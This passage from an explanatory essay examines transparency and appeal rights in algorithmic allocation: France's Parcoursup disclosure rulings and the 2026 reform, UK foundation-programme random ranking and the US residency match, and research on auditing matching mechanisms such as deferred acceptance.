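In January 2019 the Defender of Rights, France's public ombudsman, had similarly argued that publishing a course's criteria and how it applies them does not reveal what the committee thought of any particular applicant. The ombudsman wanted universities to publish the order and weight of their criteria before applications, so that pupils could choose courses knowing how they would be judged. Two commentators on the 2016 ruling, Alexandre Lallet and Pearl Nguyen Duy, could not see how releasing a jury's criteria after the results could harm the jury's independence. They added that secrecy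 favours candidates who know someone on the inside.

Committees have some reason to keep their weights secret. A committee may set its weights, look at the provisional ranking, decide that it has undervalued good writers, and change the weights. The formula is then part of how it judges those applicants. Publishing weights in advance could also tempt schools to mark generously in the subjects that count most.

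But the second worry only justifies waiting until pupils have applied, or at most until the results are out. And if a committee adjusts its weights after seeing who ranks highest, a rejected applicant has more reason to want to know. The union has the better argument, at least for the period after admissions.

The Court of Auditors, which examines how the state spends money and runs its services, came down on the same side in February 2020, two months before the constitutional ruling. It found the committees hard to compare to juries, partly because they only make proposals and the head of the institution decides. It also found that:

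- the published expectations did not always match the settings that committees finally chose;
- committees worked in an increasingly automated way and relied more and more on software for a first ranking.

The auditors recommended publishing the algorithms behind these first rankings and repealing the secrecy paragraph. The Conseil constitutionnel mentions their findings in its commentary but not in its decision. The findings are quite damaging to the decision, because the judges assumed that each application gets a real human assessment since the law requires one, while the auditors had looked at what committees were doing.

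### What an applicant can learn, and when

The decision leaves an applicant with different rights at each stage:

| Stage | What she can learn | Who else can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The knowledge and skills the course expects, and its general criteria for examining applications | Anyone |
| After a refusal, if she asks | The order and weight the course gave to its general criteria, any details it added to them, and the academic reasons for its decision. The answer can include the criteria used by a local algorithm | Nobody else has a right to it |
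| After the process, in a public report | The criteria the course used, and how far it used an algorithm | Anyone |

Courses have had to display their general criteria since a decree of March 2019. The platform now also shows how many places a course has, how far down its list it went the year before, and what sort of pupils received offers. One popular law degree "regularly" made offers to pupils with an average above 14 and "rarely" to those with 12. Pupils can also look up their chances in a simulator, which they used 14.5 million times in the last campaign before the ethics committee's 2026 report.

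All this is useful to someone deciding where to apply but, as Roussel and colleagues point out, it describes last year's results, not the criteria the course will use this year. Manon might learn that pupils with her marks usually get in, but not that the committee has just stopped giving extra weight to maths.

An applicant can ask about the weights only after the course has turned her down, and the process is slow. *Parcoursup 2025* (DRAIO des Hauts de France, 2025), a newsletter from the education authority in the Lille region, gives the dates for that year. Applicants could see courses' final decisions from 12 September and had until 13 October to ask for reasons. The course then had two months to reply, so someone who asked on the last day might not get an answer until mid-December, near the end of the first term.

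The same newsletter tells courses where to find model letters for these replies. A model letter can contain real reasons if someone fills it in properly, but CNIL complained about standard letters, among other things, in 2017. An applicant who gets one now should check that it gives the weights, since the Conseil constitutionnel expressly mentioned them.

Nothing in the decision stops applicants from sharing what they are told. A union could collect replies from applicants rejected by the same course and use them to work out the course's formula. This would be laborious with some 14,000 courses, and it wouldn't reveal whether the committee had applied the formula correctly to the people it admitted. Applicants don't receive the spreadsheet itself at any stage of the process.

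### The published reports

The condition that the Conseil constitutionnel set in 2020 is now routine paperwork. Courses fill in an online form each autumn, and the platform produces a report for the head of the institution to sign. It has four parts:

- figures on applications, rankings and admissions, which the platform calculates;
- the criteria and how the committee examined applications;
- advice for next year's applicants;
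- answers to set questions, including what leads a course not to rank an applicant at all.

The Lille authority reminds schools in another note, DRAIO des Hauts de France's *MÉMO n°7* (2025), that they must also say how far they used algorithms. It warns in its newsletter that an applicant can raise a missing report in court.

Many reports are missing all the same. Roussel and colleagues looked at the courses that took part in the 2025 campaign:

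| Report from the previous campaign | Share of courses |
|---|---|
| Published | 73% |
| Missing because the course was new | 3% |
| Missing because the course takes any apprentice with a contract and examines no applications | 12% |
| Missing without explanation | 12% |

Excluding new courses and apprenticeships, about one in seven courses that should have published a report, or roughly 3,000, had not done so five years after the ruling. The committee wants penalties for these courses.

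The reports that exist vary in detail. The committee's main complaint is that selective courses still don't state the simple criteria they use to refuse applicants, such as a minimum mark in maths. The report's many tables show the profiles of refused applicants but not the rule that excluded them, although the ministry's instructions expressly ask for it. The committee has been making recommendations about this for eight years. It notes that each course is responsible for its own criteria, which helps to explain why the committee has had so little success.

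Manon would probably learn from the report that the course considers marks in maths and French, and perhaps that it uses the ministry's spreadsheet. The condition does not expressly require disclosure of the weights. She would learn more by asking for reasons.

Applicants for master's degrees can find out less. They apply through a separate platform, Mon Master, which has no such report yet. The ethics committee recommended one in 2024.

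### The protests of 2026

Disclosure rules changed little after the 2020 decision, and officials were still relying on it when they wrote to schools in autumn 2025. The pressure for change came from pupils. In a February 2026 debate, a speaker in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 10 février 2026* (2026) said many pupils were certain that algorithms had decided their future without anyone really examining their file. The speaker added that this might or might not be true, depending on the case. Pupils cannot find out under the present rules.

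From late September pupils blockaded schools across France, at first over timetables, class sizes and a lack of teachers. Parcoursup, the admissions platform, soon became part of the dispute. Carbonnet (2026), in *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »*, reported that 400 to 500 schools were still blocked on 5 October, the day after the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had asked his ministers for more transparency on the platform. Two weeks later the government was still defending Parcoursup. Boero (2026), in *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue*, gives official results showing that a record 1,046,000 people applied that year and that 91.5 percent of those still at school received an offer.

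On 26 October the government gave way and announced, in the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (2026), that a new system would replace Parcoursup in 2028. A committee of pupils and teachers was to make its first recommendations by the end of November. For the 2027 campaign, which Parcoursup will still run, the government promised that every course's criteria for examining applications would be public and understandable to everyone, and that courses would explain every refusal.

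The second promise would be a real change, because at present only applicants who ask within a month get an explanation. Staff on a course with 900 applicants and 100 places would have to write hundreds of letters, and would be strongly tempted to send everyone the same one.

What the first promise adds is less clear, because general criteria have been public since 2019. If the ministry also means the weights, applicants would get, before applying, the information the Defender of Rights asked for in 2019. Universities can already publish the weights, but while the secrecy paragraph remains in force, an applicant or a union would struggle to make one do so in court. The government has said it will introduce a bill if the reform needs one.

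More disclosure would not resolve every complaint. In 2025, 11.1 percent of school leavers in the Paris region received no offer, compared with 5.8 percent elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues think this is mainly because the region has too few vocational courses and too many that attract applicants from all over France. France's computing society makes a similar point in *Parcoursup* (Alayrangues, 2026), which compares the platform to a thermometer that measures how the state has failed young people. The government promised 15,000 extra places on the day it announced the platform's replacement.

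According to *Suppression de Parcoursup, et après ?* (Mollier-Sabet, 2026), which covers a Senate debate on 4 November, the government has promised to abolish Parcoursup for the 2027 campaign, but the ministry's statement gives the date as 2028. If the ministry's date is right, much of the work will fall to whoever wins the presidential election in spring 2027. LCP's *Manifestations lycéennes* (2026) reports that, among the candidates, Jean-Luc Mélenchon would abolish the platform, Marine Le Pen would reform it to make it more transparent, and Bruno Retailleau would build a new one that openly selects on merit.

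## What can doctors challenge when a match or a lottery assigns their posts?

Applicants rejected by a French university course can ask how it ranked them, but new doctors in Britain have no comparable explanation to request, because a computer has ranked them at random since 2024. British doctors challenged an earlier computerised selection system in court in 2007, and American doctors have sued over the design of their own system.

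### The selection round of 2007

In early 2007 junior doctors across the UK applied for specialist training through a new website, the Medical Training Application Service (MTAS). They could name only four choices, whereas previously they could apply separately for many posts. Senior doctors scored the forms to decide whom to interview, so MTAS was not fully an allocation algorithm, but they depended on it to show them the files.

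A Review Group of medical leaders examined the round while it was still running and found that shortlisters sometimes could not see part of an application. Some referees reported that the website accepted only "No" as an answer to whether they would employ the doctor again. The form was also poor. Its designers had written it for the lowest level of entry, which left experienced doctors little room to describe their achievements, and commercial websites sold answers to its free-text questions.

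*Aspiring to Excellence* (Tooke, 2008), the report of an independent inquiry, concluded that several of the problems blamed on the computer were not technical failures. One team in the Department of Health built the software while another wrote the selection rules, and the rules kept changing after the website had opened. A strong candidate who missed an interview would have struggled to find out whether the cause was a hidden page or a scoring scheme that gave her research little credit.

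The Review Group considered abandoning the round but decided against it, partly because doctors had already put so much work into it and the interviews seemed to be going well. But it could not guarantee that the rejected candidates had been treated fairly, so it gave every eligible applicant in England at least one interview, for their first choice. Applicants first saw how much competition each post had and could reorder their four choices. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland interviewed everyone for all their choices.

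Doctors could benefit from this without proving that a shortlister had misjudged their form. That was sensible, because the group had little data and relied largely on anecdotes. But the remedy was only partial in England, where a doctor whom shortlisters had wrongly rejected four times got only one interview.

### Remedy UK in the High Court

Remedy UK, a group of junior doctors, asked the High Court to review the government's decision to carry on. They argued that the system could not cope with demand, did not let doctors attach a CV and had suffered security breaches, according to Public Finance (2007). At first they wanted the court to scrap the whole system. BMJ's *Remedy UK loses high court case* (2007) reports that by the hearing they were asking instead for the interviews held so far to count only towards temporary posts.

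Mr Justice Goldring rejected Legal Remedy's challenge. He called MTAS a "dreadful mess" and said the doctors had "an entirely justifiable sense of grievance", but he did not think this made the decision to continue unlawful. According to the case summary *Legal Remedy UK Ltd, Regina (on the Application Of)*, he reasoned that the decision balanced questions of public policy in a specialist field, and that a court had to beware of becoming the policy maker. The more a decision looked like policy, the less likely the court was to find an abuse of power.

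The Italian judges in ruling 8472/2019 were much less patient with a ministry that could not explain its system. Some of the difference is that the Italian teachers were contesting their own placements, while Remedy UK wanted to downgrade everyone's, including those of doctors who had interviewed well and done nothing wrong. Goldring added that individual doctors might still have good grounds under employment law. So a doctor whose shortlisters never saw half her form may have had a better case alone than thousands of doctors had together, provided she could find out what the shortlisters saw.

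No ruling could have satisfied everyone. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said there were too few training posts, so 12,000 doctors would not get one.

### Who makes the offers in the American match

In the United States, hospitals interview new doctors and rank them by their own judgement, and the doctors rank the hospitals. The National Resident Matching Program then runs a form of deferred acceptance on these rankings. In the 1990s medical students argued that its algorithm favoured the hospitals.

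Suppose Priya prefers a hospital in Boston to one in Chicago, and Sam prefers Chicago to Boston. Boston would rather have Sam, and Chicago would rather have Priya. If the applicants propose, Priya gets Boston and Sam gets Chicago. These posts are swapped if the hospitals propose. Both assignments are stable and free of justified envy, so that criterion can't be used to choose between them. The old algorithm worked more like the version in which hospitals propose.

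The economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson, whose company ran the match's computing, designed a replacement in which applicants propose. The students were right about the principle, but when Roth and Peranson tested the new design on lists from earlier years, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different post. Doctors interview at few hospitals, so there are few chances for a conflict like the one between Boston and Chicago. A doctor could not have known whether she was the one in a thousand, because she never saw the hospitals' lists.

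A doctor cannot see how hospitals ranked her or appeal against her position on a hospital's list. The match result binds both her and the hospital. She can report a hospital that breaks the match's rules, for instance by demanding to know how she ranked it, or ask to be released from the result because of serious hardship.

### An antitrust suit that Congress stopped

In 2002 three doctors challenged the design on other grounds, claiming in *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges* that the match's organisers and a number of hospitals were illegally restraining competition. A doctor who gets a single binding placement has no rival offer to bargain with, and the doctors argued that this held down their pay. Changing who makes the proposals would not have answered this complaint, since the applicant would still end up with one post.

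In February 2004 a federal judge let the central claim go ahead. Two months later Congress passed a pensions law with a section on medical matching. Under that section, running or taking part in a match does not break antitrust law, and courts cannot admit evidence of the match to support an antitrust claim, even in cases that were already pending. The judge dismissed the suit that summer. Doctors can still sue hospitals that agree to fix pay, but they have to prove the agreement without relying on the match.

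Congress could repeal the exemption, and a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on it in May 2025. Until the law changes, American doctors who object to the match on these grounds have to persuade politicians.

### Britain gives up scores

The UK Foundation Programme covers a doctor's first two years of work. Its office, UKFPO, assigns each applicant to a foundation school, a group of hospitals covering a large region or a whole country. There have been 18 schools since 2024, and applicants rank all of them.

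Until the 2023 intake, the UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) ranked applicants by a score that combined their performance at medical school with a national test of judgement at work. It then ran a serial dictatorship, in which each applicant, in order of score, received their highest preference still available, as UKFPO's *What was looked at* explains.

Peter Prinsley, a surgeon and Labour MP who dislikes the present system, conceded in a debate that the previous test was stressful and consistently disadvantaged candidates from ethnic minorities (*Junior Doctors’ Foundation Programme*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Stephen Kinnock, also cited a lack of standardisation between medical schools. In a consultation with over 14,500 responses, 66 percent favoured the replacement, preference informed allocation.

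The office places some applicants before the algorithm starts, on grounds such as caring duties or ill health. UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* describes the rest of the process, which stays the same for 2027:

1. After preference lists close, the computer gives every applicant a rank.
2. In the first pass, it goes down the ranks and places each applicant whose first-choice school still has room. It skips everyone else.
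3. In the second pass, it goes down the ranks again and gives each unplaced applicant the highest school on her list that still has room.

### What the first pass does

Three doctors are applying to three schools with one place each:

| Doctor | Rank | Preference list |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | London, Wessex, Northern Ireland |
| Beth | 2 | London, Wessex, Northern Ireland |
| Callum | 3 | Wessex, London, Northern Ireland |

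Under a serial dictatorship, Omar gets London, Beth gets Wessex and Callum goes to Northern Ireland. Under the new rule, Omar gets London in the first pass, the computer skips Beth, and Callum gets Wessex. Beth goes to Northern Ireland in the second pass. Two doctors now have their first choice instead of one, but Beth has lost Wessex to someone with a worse rank.

She could have got the place by listing it first. The new rule is not strategy-proof, meaning that applicants can gain by misstating their preferences. The old rule was strategy-proof as long as applicants ranked every school. The new rule has the same weakness as Boston's old school assignment rule, but only for first choices. The Review Group complained of a similar problem in 2007, when general practice appointed doctors according to how high they had listed it. The group said this produced "the best of those who say they are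 most committed".

When it presented the options, UKFPO wrote that "the difference would be how applicants are ranked". In its modelling, 79.5 percent of applicants got their first choice under the new system, compared with 73.9 percent under the old one. That improvement comes from the first pass, not from the random rank. If 150 people put a school with 100 places first, the first pass admits 100 of them, whatever their ranks. If only 80 do, it admits all 80. Apart from complications with couples, the number of applicants who get their first choice depends on the lists and the places, not on the ranks. The office could have got the same improvement by keeping the scores and adding the first pass.

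The people who answered the consultation were therefore choosing between two packages. The result doesn't tell us how many of them wanted random ranks.

UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) lets readers see what happened to the doctors who missed out. The last row is calculated from its figures, which for 2026 exclude doctors on the reserve list.

| | 2023 (scores) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
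|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got first choice | 71% | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| Got one of top five | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Got second choice, among those who missed their first | 50% | 31% | 29% | 34% |

More doctors get their first choice than under scoring, but those who miss it are much less likely to get their second. Beth, for example, got neither. The share who end up outside their top five is about the same as before. Kinnock correctly told MPs that the share getting their first choice had risen from 71 to 82 percent, but the 71 percent was from 2023, the worst of the last seven years of scoring. In 2019 the figure was 78 percent.

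Prinsley doubts that even the 82 percent means much, because he thinks students put a realistic school first instead of the one they want. The share of students getting their first choice rose by eight percentage points between 2024 and 2025 although the rule had not changed, which could mean that students had learned to play it safe. Places or tastes may also have changed, and only the students know what they really wanted. The first pass rewards this caution, though Prinsley blames the random rank. Under a serial dictatorship with random ranks, Beth would have had no reason to hide her preference for London.

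### Couples, and one number used three times

Two applicants can link their applications to go to the same school. The computer places both of them using the worse of their two ranks. If ranks are random, that rank is on average two-thirds of the way down the list, and for three couples in four it is in the bottom half. If no school has two places left when their turn comes, the computer breaks the link and restarts the allocation for everybody. American couples can instead rank pairs of posts, so they can ask for two hospitals in the same city.

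A doctor assigned to a foundation school still needs a particular programme of jobs within it. Some schools first assign doctors to a smaller group of hospitals. The computer uses the same rank at each stage. In *Foundation programme recruitment*, the BMA says it wants doctors to get a new rank at each stage and a chance to swap programmes.

Drawing new ranks at each stage would spread the bad luck among more applicants, though it would not create more good jobs. With a single draw, a tenth of applicants are in the bottom tenth at every stage, whereas with two independent draws only about one in a hundred would be there both times. The only good argument for reusing the first rank seems to be that it is simpler.

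Many doctors dislike the system even when they get their first choice. *UK foundation doctors perceptions of preference informed allocation*, a survey of 1,340 first-year doctors published in January 2026, found that most disagreed that it was equitable, although 75 percent had their first-choice school. They were still glad to have avoided the judgement test. Graduates from abroad and from ethnic minorities viewed the system more favourably than white and UK-trained doctors did. Only 14 percent of those eligible replied, but the share with their first choice is close to the national figure for 2024, so disappointed doctors do not seem to be heavily overrepresented.

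Prinsley would let medical schools arrange the first year themselves, because they know which students have children or health problems. This might well produce kinder placements. It would also bring back personal judgement, and a student who disagreed with her placement would have to challenge the people who had taught her.

### What the office will hear an appeal about

According to UKFPO's *Appeals*, applicants can appeal against decisions on eligibility, pre-allocation (early placement for people with special circumstances), clinical assessments and transfers between foundation schools. They cannot appeal against the allocation or the match to a programme, and there is no national process for swaps.

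An MP suggested to Kinnock that a system without appeals could not be fair. Kinnock replied that doctors who miss their first choice "are welcome to re-engage with the system". He may have meant transfers, but this is unclear.

A doctor's circumstances therefore count mainly in pre-allocation. Doctors can apply for it if they are a parent or guardian, are a carer, have a health condition or disability, come from a disadvantaged background, or face extraordinary circumstances. For 2027, UKFPO has narrowed the options for parents and for doctors with health conditions, and will place them only near their medical school or, if they apply by another route, where they already live.

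An independent panel decides these appeals, and its decision is final, according to UKFPO's *Appeals process*. Applicants had less than a week to appeal in January 2026. UKFPO's *Pre-Allocation application outcomes* says they could not correct mistakes in their original application or add evidence they had left out. The panel therefore cannot help a doctor who uploaded the wrong medical letter, though it can correct an official's misreading of the right one. Results came out on 5 February, five weeks before the main allocation, which was early enough to give one doctor a place without taking it from another.

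The design is harder to challenge. A doctor who asked a court to strike down random ranks would probably meet Goldring's objection that this is a policy question, and the office could point to its consultation. In France, the Conseil d'État could annul the instructions on university lotteries because the law gave a closed list of criteria. British doctors may have a better chance outside the courts. In April 2026 the health minister Karin Smyth confirmed in an answer, *Doctors* (Smyth, 2026), that NHS England was reviewing the method, with no date for the result.

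### When the rank decides whether a doctor gets a post

For most applicants, rank affects where they work. The Medical Training (Prioritisation) Act 2026 made rank more important for some, because the office must now place a priority group, mainly UK medical graduates, before anyone else. In March 2026 every place went to that group. UKFPO's *UKFP 2026 Reserve Allocation Update* (2026) reports that 188 applicants still had no post when the last reserve round ended in August.

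In other years, some places may be left over after priority applicants are placed. UKFPO's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme* gives an example with 1,200 places, 1,000 priority applicants and 500 non-priority applicants. The 200 non-priority applicants with the best ranks get posts, and the other 300 go on a reserve list. The random number determines whether these 500 doctors can start work at all that summer.

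Such a doctor can argue that the office put her in the wrong group. She cannot get a court to strike down the groups, because Parliament set them by statute. During the debate, one MP complained that British students at the overseas campuses of UK medical schools had been excluded. Only the government and Parliament can do much about their exclusion.

### What would show that the draw was fair?

A doctor given a random rank can ask only whether the office drew the number properly and used it correctly. If she is ranked 10,000th, she cannot show that she should have been 3,000th, because there is no rank she should have had. A test score is different because, if an examiner adds it up wrongly, someone can mark the paper again.

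The office has changed its policy on telling doctors their ranks. UKFPO's *UKFP 2024* (2024) promised the first intake their ranks after the programme match in July. For 2026, an earlier version of UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* ruled out disclosure at any stage of the allocation. For 2027, the office will tell everyone who still has a place their rank at the end of the recruitment process, and others can ask for theirs by email.

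This helps with the second question, but a rank is not much use alone. The office would also need to publish, for each school, whether the school filled up in the first or second pass and the last rank it admitted in that pass. Beth could then see that London and Wessex had both filled up with people who put them first, and that the last rank London admitted was 1. She would know that the computer had followed the rule, and that the rule was the reason she missed out on Wessex. For 18 schools, this would take an 18-row table and a note about couples.

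Whether the draw was fair is a separate matter. UKFPO calls the ranks "computer-generated" and says that marks and priority status do not affect them, but its published rules do not describe how the computer generates them. When MPs called the system random, Kinnock objected that most people get their first choice, which describes the results rather than how the ranks are generated.

Statistics could reveal a crude bias. Among the 10,810 doctors placed in March 2026, a fair draw should give any large group an average rank of about 5,400. The average for 200 graduates of one medical school would normally fall within about 440 of that figure, so an average of 6,300 would be very hard to attribute to chance. But no such test would detect that someone had moved a single friend from 9,000th to 50th.

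To rule that out, the office would have to show how it conducted the draw. It would need to fix the list of applicants beforehand, use a source of randomness that its staff could not choose or predict, and keep a record proving that it drew only once. Otherwise someone could run the draw several times and keep the result they liked. This matters in practice because the allocation restarts after a broken link, and the rules should state that everyone keeps the same rank when it does. The office already takes one important precaution by generating the ranks only after preference lists have closed, so nobody can adjust her list to suit her number. It could use existing technical methods to prove the rest without publishing anyone's name.

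## Can candidates check a placement without seeing the code?

A candidate in a deferred acceptance match should get the first post on her list whose cutoff she meets, so she can check her result without seeing the source code or anyone else's name.

But this only tells her that her placement fits the published numbers. Suppose Paola has 70 points and wanted a school with two places. She didn't get in, and the authority published a cutoff of 80. Any of these could have happened:

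| Who got the two places | Who could notice a problem |
|---|---|
| Teachers with 90 and 80 points | Nobody, because the result is right |
| A teacher with 90 points and an official's friend with 50 | The friend |
| A teacher with 90 points, while the authority kept the other place back | Someone who counts the new arrivals |
| Teachers with 90 and 80 points, but the second invented 20 of hers | Someone who knows her real record |

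Paola sees the same thing in every row. If she was next in line, then in every row except the first she lost a place she was entitled to.

Authorities have made mistakes like these, and some have cheated. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, quote an audit of Chicago's elementary schools for 2016–17. Nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 admissions failed the audit. Some principals had favoured particular families or weeded out applicants, others didn't know the rules, and some failures may have been paperwork errors. In Washington, D.C., according to Sirguiado and Xie, officials let seven politically connected families bypass the school lottery in 2015.

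### Right result, promised rule

In *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, Hakimov and Raghavan (2026) separate two doubts a pupil might have. She may doubt that the authority worked out her match correctly, or that it used the promised procedure at all. They call the first the verifiability problem and the second the transparency problem.

They show that the authority can solve the verifiability problem either by publishing cutoffs or by asking pupils for one school at a time, which lets each pupil learn how the procedure responds to her. It can solve the transparency problem by doing both. Hakimov explains in a seminar abstract that pupils would then notice if a corrupt official switched the procedure or gave out false information. A laboratory experiment strongly supported these solutions.

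Publishing cutoffs takes little effort, but asking candidates for one school at a time takes many rounds. French applicants already answer offers over several weeks, but a ministry moving 100,000 teachers over the summer may not have that long.

### What if every candidate checks?

In *Transparent matching mechanisms*, Möller (2026) asks in what ways an authority could depart from its announced rule without being detected. In his main model, everyone can see all the priorities and the whole assignment, but each preference list is private.

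A candidate has an "innocent explanation" for an assignment μ if the announced rule g could have produced it from her own list Pᵢ and some possible lists P′₋ᵢ from the other candidates, so that g(Pᵢ, P′₋ᵢ) = μ. A deviation from the rule is "safe" if every candidate always has an innocent explanation. A rule is transparent if it has no safe deviations.

Möller proves two results about deferred acceptance:

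- A deviation is safe exactly when it always produces stable assignments.
- The rule is transparent only if it amounts to a serial dictatorship, with every post ranking the candidates in the same order.

So candidates can detect any justified envy, but they can't tell whether they got the right stable assignment. For example, once the clerk's error in Bruno's file is corrected, Ada should get her first choice, Bari, and Carla should get hers, Rome. If the ministry instead publishes Rome for Ada and Bari for Carla, each sees that her first choice went to someone with higher priority for it, and can assume that person asked for it, so neither complains.

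Placements are harder for candidates to check under top trading cycles, the rule that lets them trade priorities, than under deferred acceptance. An authority could announce top trading cycles and then not make a trade, and each of the two candidates would assume that the other hadn't wanted it. When Boston compared the two rules in 2005, it chose deferred acceptance partly because it thought trading made assignments less transparent.

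Möller argues that his results for deferred acceptance also hold if candidates see only their own scores and placements, the number of places and a cutoff for each post. The check works even if the authority lies about the cutoffs. If a published cutoff is too high, someone who got in with a lower score will notice. If it is too low, someone who missed the post will find that her score met the cutoff.

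This is reassuring, but it assumes that whoever notices a deviation will speak up. In Paola's case, only the friend with 50 points can see that the cutoff is false, and that friend has good reason to keep quiet. Möller acknowledges that his framework leaves out candidates bribed to cover up a deviation.

The argument also doesn't seem to cover a place that the authority withholds. Paola would assume that someone with 80 points held the second place, and nobody who saw only their own result could correct her. The authority would also have to publish how many people it admitted, in a form others could check.

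### How many people have to compare notes?

If one candidate can't detect an error alone, several might do so together. Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, measure how many it takes. A group detects an error if its members' placements could not have come from the announced rule, whatever lists and priorities everyone else had. The "auditability index" of a rule is the size of the smallest group that is sure to be enough in the worst case:

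#φ = max over all problems θ and wrong assignments μ of min { |A′| : group A′ detects μ }

Here φ is the rule, and a problem θ consists of every candidate's preference list and priorities.

| Rule | Auditability index |
|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | The number of candidates |

If a serial dictatorship assigns posts wrongly, someone is the first person in the order to get the wrong post. Everyone before her got the right one, so the post she should have had was still free when her turn came, and whoever holds it now must come after her. She prefers that post to her own, so the two of them can prove the error by comparing their places in the order and her preference list.

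In deferred acceptance, Ada and Carla might find that they both want to swap posts. That wouldn't prove a mistake, because a third teacher's application could have led to this result. If Bruno had listed Bari first and had priority over Ada there, he would have pushed her to Rome, she would have pushed Carla to Bari, and Carla would have pushed him out. Ada and Carla would need to see Bruno's list and priorities to rule this out. With 1,000 teachers, any of the other 998 might have had the same effect, including one who is happy with her post.

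An auditor who spot-checks a random half of the files has about a one in four chance of seeing both members of a particular pair. Seeing both would be enough to find an error in a serial dictatorship, but in deferred acceptance she would miss some errors even if she saw nearly every file.

But the index measures the worst case, and many complaints are easier to prove. If the official's friend has Paola's place, their two files are enough to prove the error under deferred acceptance as well, because Paola has justified envy. The errors that require everyone's file are those that leave no justified envy, like the one that hurt Ada and Carla.

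American school districts that moved from immediate to deferred acceptance adopted a rule that lets parents safely list their true preferences but is harder to audit.

### Stating a result and proving it

In *Structural Complexities of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski and Thomas (2024) study how long a public message must be for applicants to check their placements. They assume that all applicants know their own priorities and that applicants far outnumber schools.

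Under deferred acceptance, the authority can tell everyone their placement by publishing just one cutoff per school, however many people apply. Each applicant can then use the cutoffs to work out her own result.

If a message is also to verify the result, at least one applicant must be able to detect the error whenever the assignment is wrong, however the message is written. Gonczarowski and Thomas prove that the length of this message must grow at least in proportion to the number of applicants, and show that it need not grow faster, apart from logarithmic factors.

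If Britain used deferred acceptance to place its new doctors, nearly 11,000 people could work out where they were going from 18 cutoffs. Proving that the computer had followed the rule would take a message whose length depended on the number of people, not the number of cutoffs. The length of the proof also depends on the number of people under top trading cycles, but stating the result is harder because it can take a cutoff for every pair of schools.

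Any website could host a file with 11,000 lines, but most applicants couldn't interpret it, and a simple version would consist of other people's lists and priorities.

### Checking a reserved place

Quotas complicate the check because they give a school more than one cutoff. *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions* (Hu and Zhang, 2025) studies cities where sought-after high schools reserve places for pupils from particular middle schools. Officials there want each pupil to be able to check both her school and the type of place she got.

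Suppose a school has one open place and two reserved for students from a rural middle school. A common procedure fills the open place first, then the reserved ones, and then turns any unused reserved place into an open one.

| Pupil | Score | From the rural school? | Type of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 90 | No | Open |
| Mei | 85 | Yes | Reserved |
| Tao | 80 | No | Open, after nobody else claimed the second reserved place |

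The right three pupils got in, but Mei has a reserved place while Tao, who scored lower, has an open one. Pupils who see this tend to think the school has made a mistake. Some cities have dropped the procedure for this reason, including Shenzhen in 2022.

Of the 35 major cities that Hu and Zhang list, 23 allocate reserved and open places in separate stages. Pupils can check each stage against its own cutoffs, but they have to decide whether to accept a place in the first stage or risk waiting for a better one in the second.

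Hu and Zhang prove that a one-stage procedure that never forces a pupil into a school she finds unacceptable can be both strategy-proof and checkable in this way, but only if it is deferred acceptance with one of two rules for filling places. They recommend the rule that fills open places first and uses as few reserved places as possible. Under that rule, Mei would get an open place and Tao would still get in.

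They assume that the published cutoffs are true and that the authority follows its procedure. Mei could therefore understand her result better than under the old procedure, but she would be no better protected than Paola against an official who lied.

### What Italy's lists add

Italy's published lists of assigned teachers, with their scores and other priority rights, would help Paola a good deal. She could see the friend's 50 points without relying on the friend to report them. She could also count the names and find that a place was missing. If a teacher had invented 20 points, a former colleague might recognise her name and know she hadn't worked the years she claimed.

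Sirguiado and Xie explain why such lists are particularly useful against favouritism. They call a rule "credible" if the authority can't make a candidate better off by departing from it undetected. Deferred acceptance is credible when priorities are public and every candidate sees the whole assignment. Any change that escapes notice must produce another stable assignment, and deferred acceptance already gives every candidate the best post she could have in any stable assignment. An official could therefore harm Ada and Carla without anyone noticing, but couldn't get a friend a better post undetected.

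Immediate acceptance is not credible even if the authority publishes everyone's placement. A candidate who loses a post to someone with lower priority can't tell, without asking her, whether she won it fairly by listing it higher. This is consistent with the auditability index, under which two people are enough to check a placement, because the index assumes that candidates can talk to each other.

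If students see only their own placements, top trading cycles becomes more credible than deferred acceptance. Sirguiado and Xie think most real systems are closer to this situation. Even if everyone's placement is public, deferred acceptance is no longer more credible than top trading cycles when a lottery breaks ties and students can't see each other's numbers. A list of names without scores or lottery numbers would therefore be much less useful than Italy's.

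The lists reduce teachers' privacy. Anyone, including a violent former partner, can use them to find out where a teacher works. Some teachers have priority because they have a disability or care for a relative, so publishing their priority rights can reveal something about their health or their family's.

The ministry could replace names with codes. Each teacher could still find her own row and check that her score was right, and anyone could check that the scores were in order. But former colleagues couldn't spot a teacher whose points were invented, and an official could hide a vacant post by adding a row for someone who doesn't exist. A reasonable compromise might be to publish codes and total scores, and let a candidate see the name and grounds of the person who holds a post she asked for. This would still reveal something private about that person, but only to candidates who had asked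 for the same post.

A cutoff can reveal one person's score. If a school has one vacancy, its cutoff is the score of the teacher who got it, and everyone at the school knows who that is.

### Which tool catches which error?

Candidates' own checks leave gaps that other tools can partly fill.

| Tool | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules with a worked example | An unlawful or ambiguous rule | A program that does something else |
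| Source code | A program that departs from the rule | Wrong data, or the use of a different version |
| Test cases | Wrong results in the situations tested | Wrong data, and situations nobody thought of |
| Independent re-run on the real data | Program errors, changes by hand, places kept back | False facts in the files, or an unlawful rule |
| Lottery seed committed in advance | A rigged or repeated draw | Anything that goes wrong after the draw |

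**Test cases** are probably the most neglected of these. A test case is a small invented set of candidates and posts, with the right result worked out by hand. The authority runs it through the real program and publishes the output. A test with Irene, Luca and Marta would have shown in 2022 where the Italian program restarted its search. Another would have settled the union's 2023 question about extra hours, which the ministry's officials could not answer. A supplier can also run tests for a union without handing over its code.

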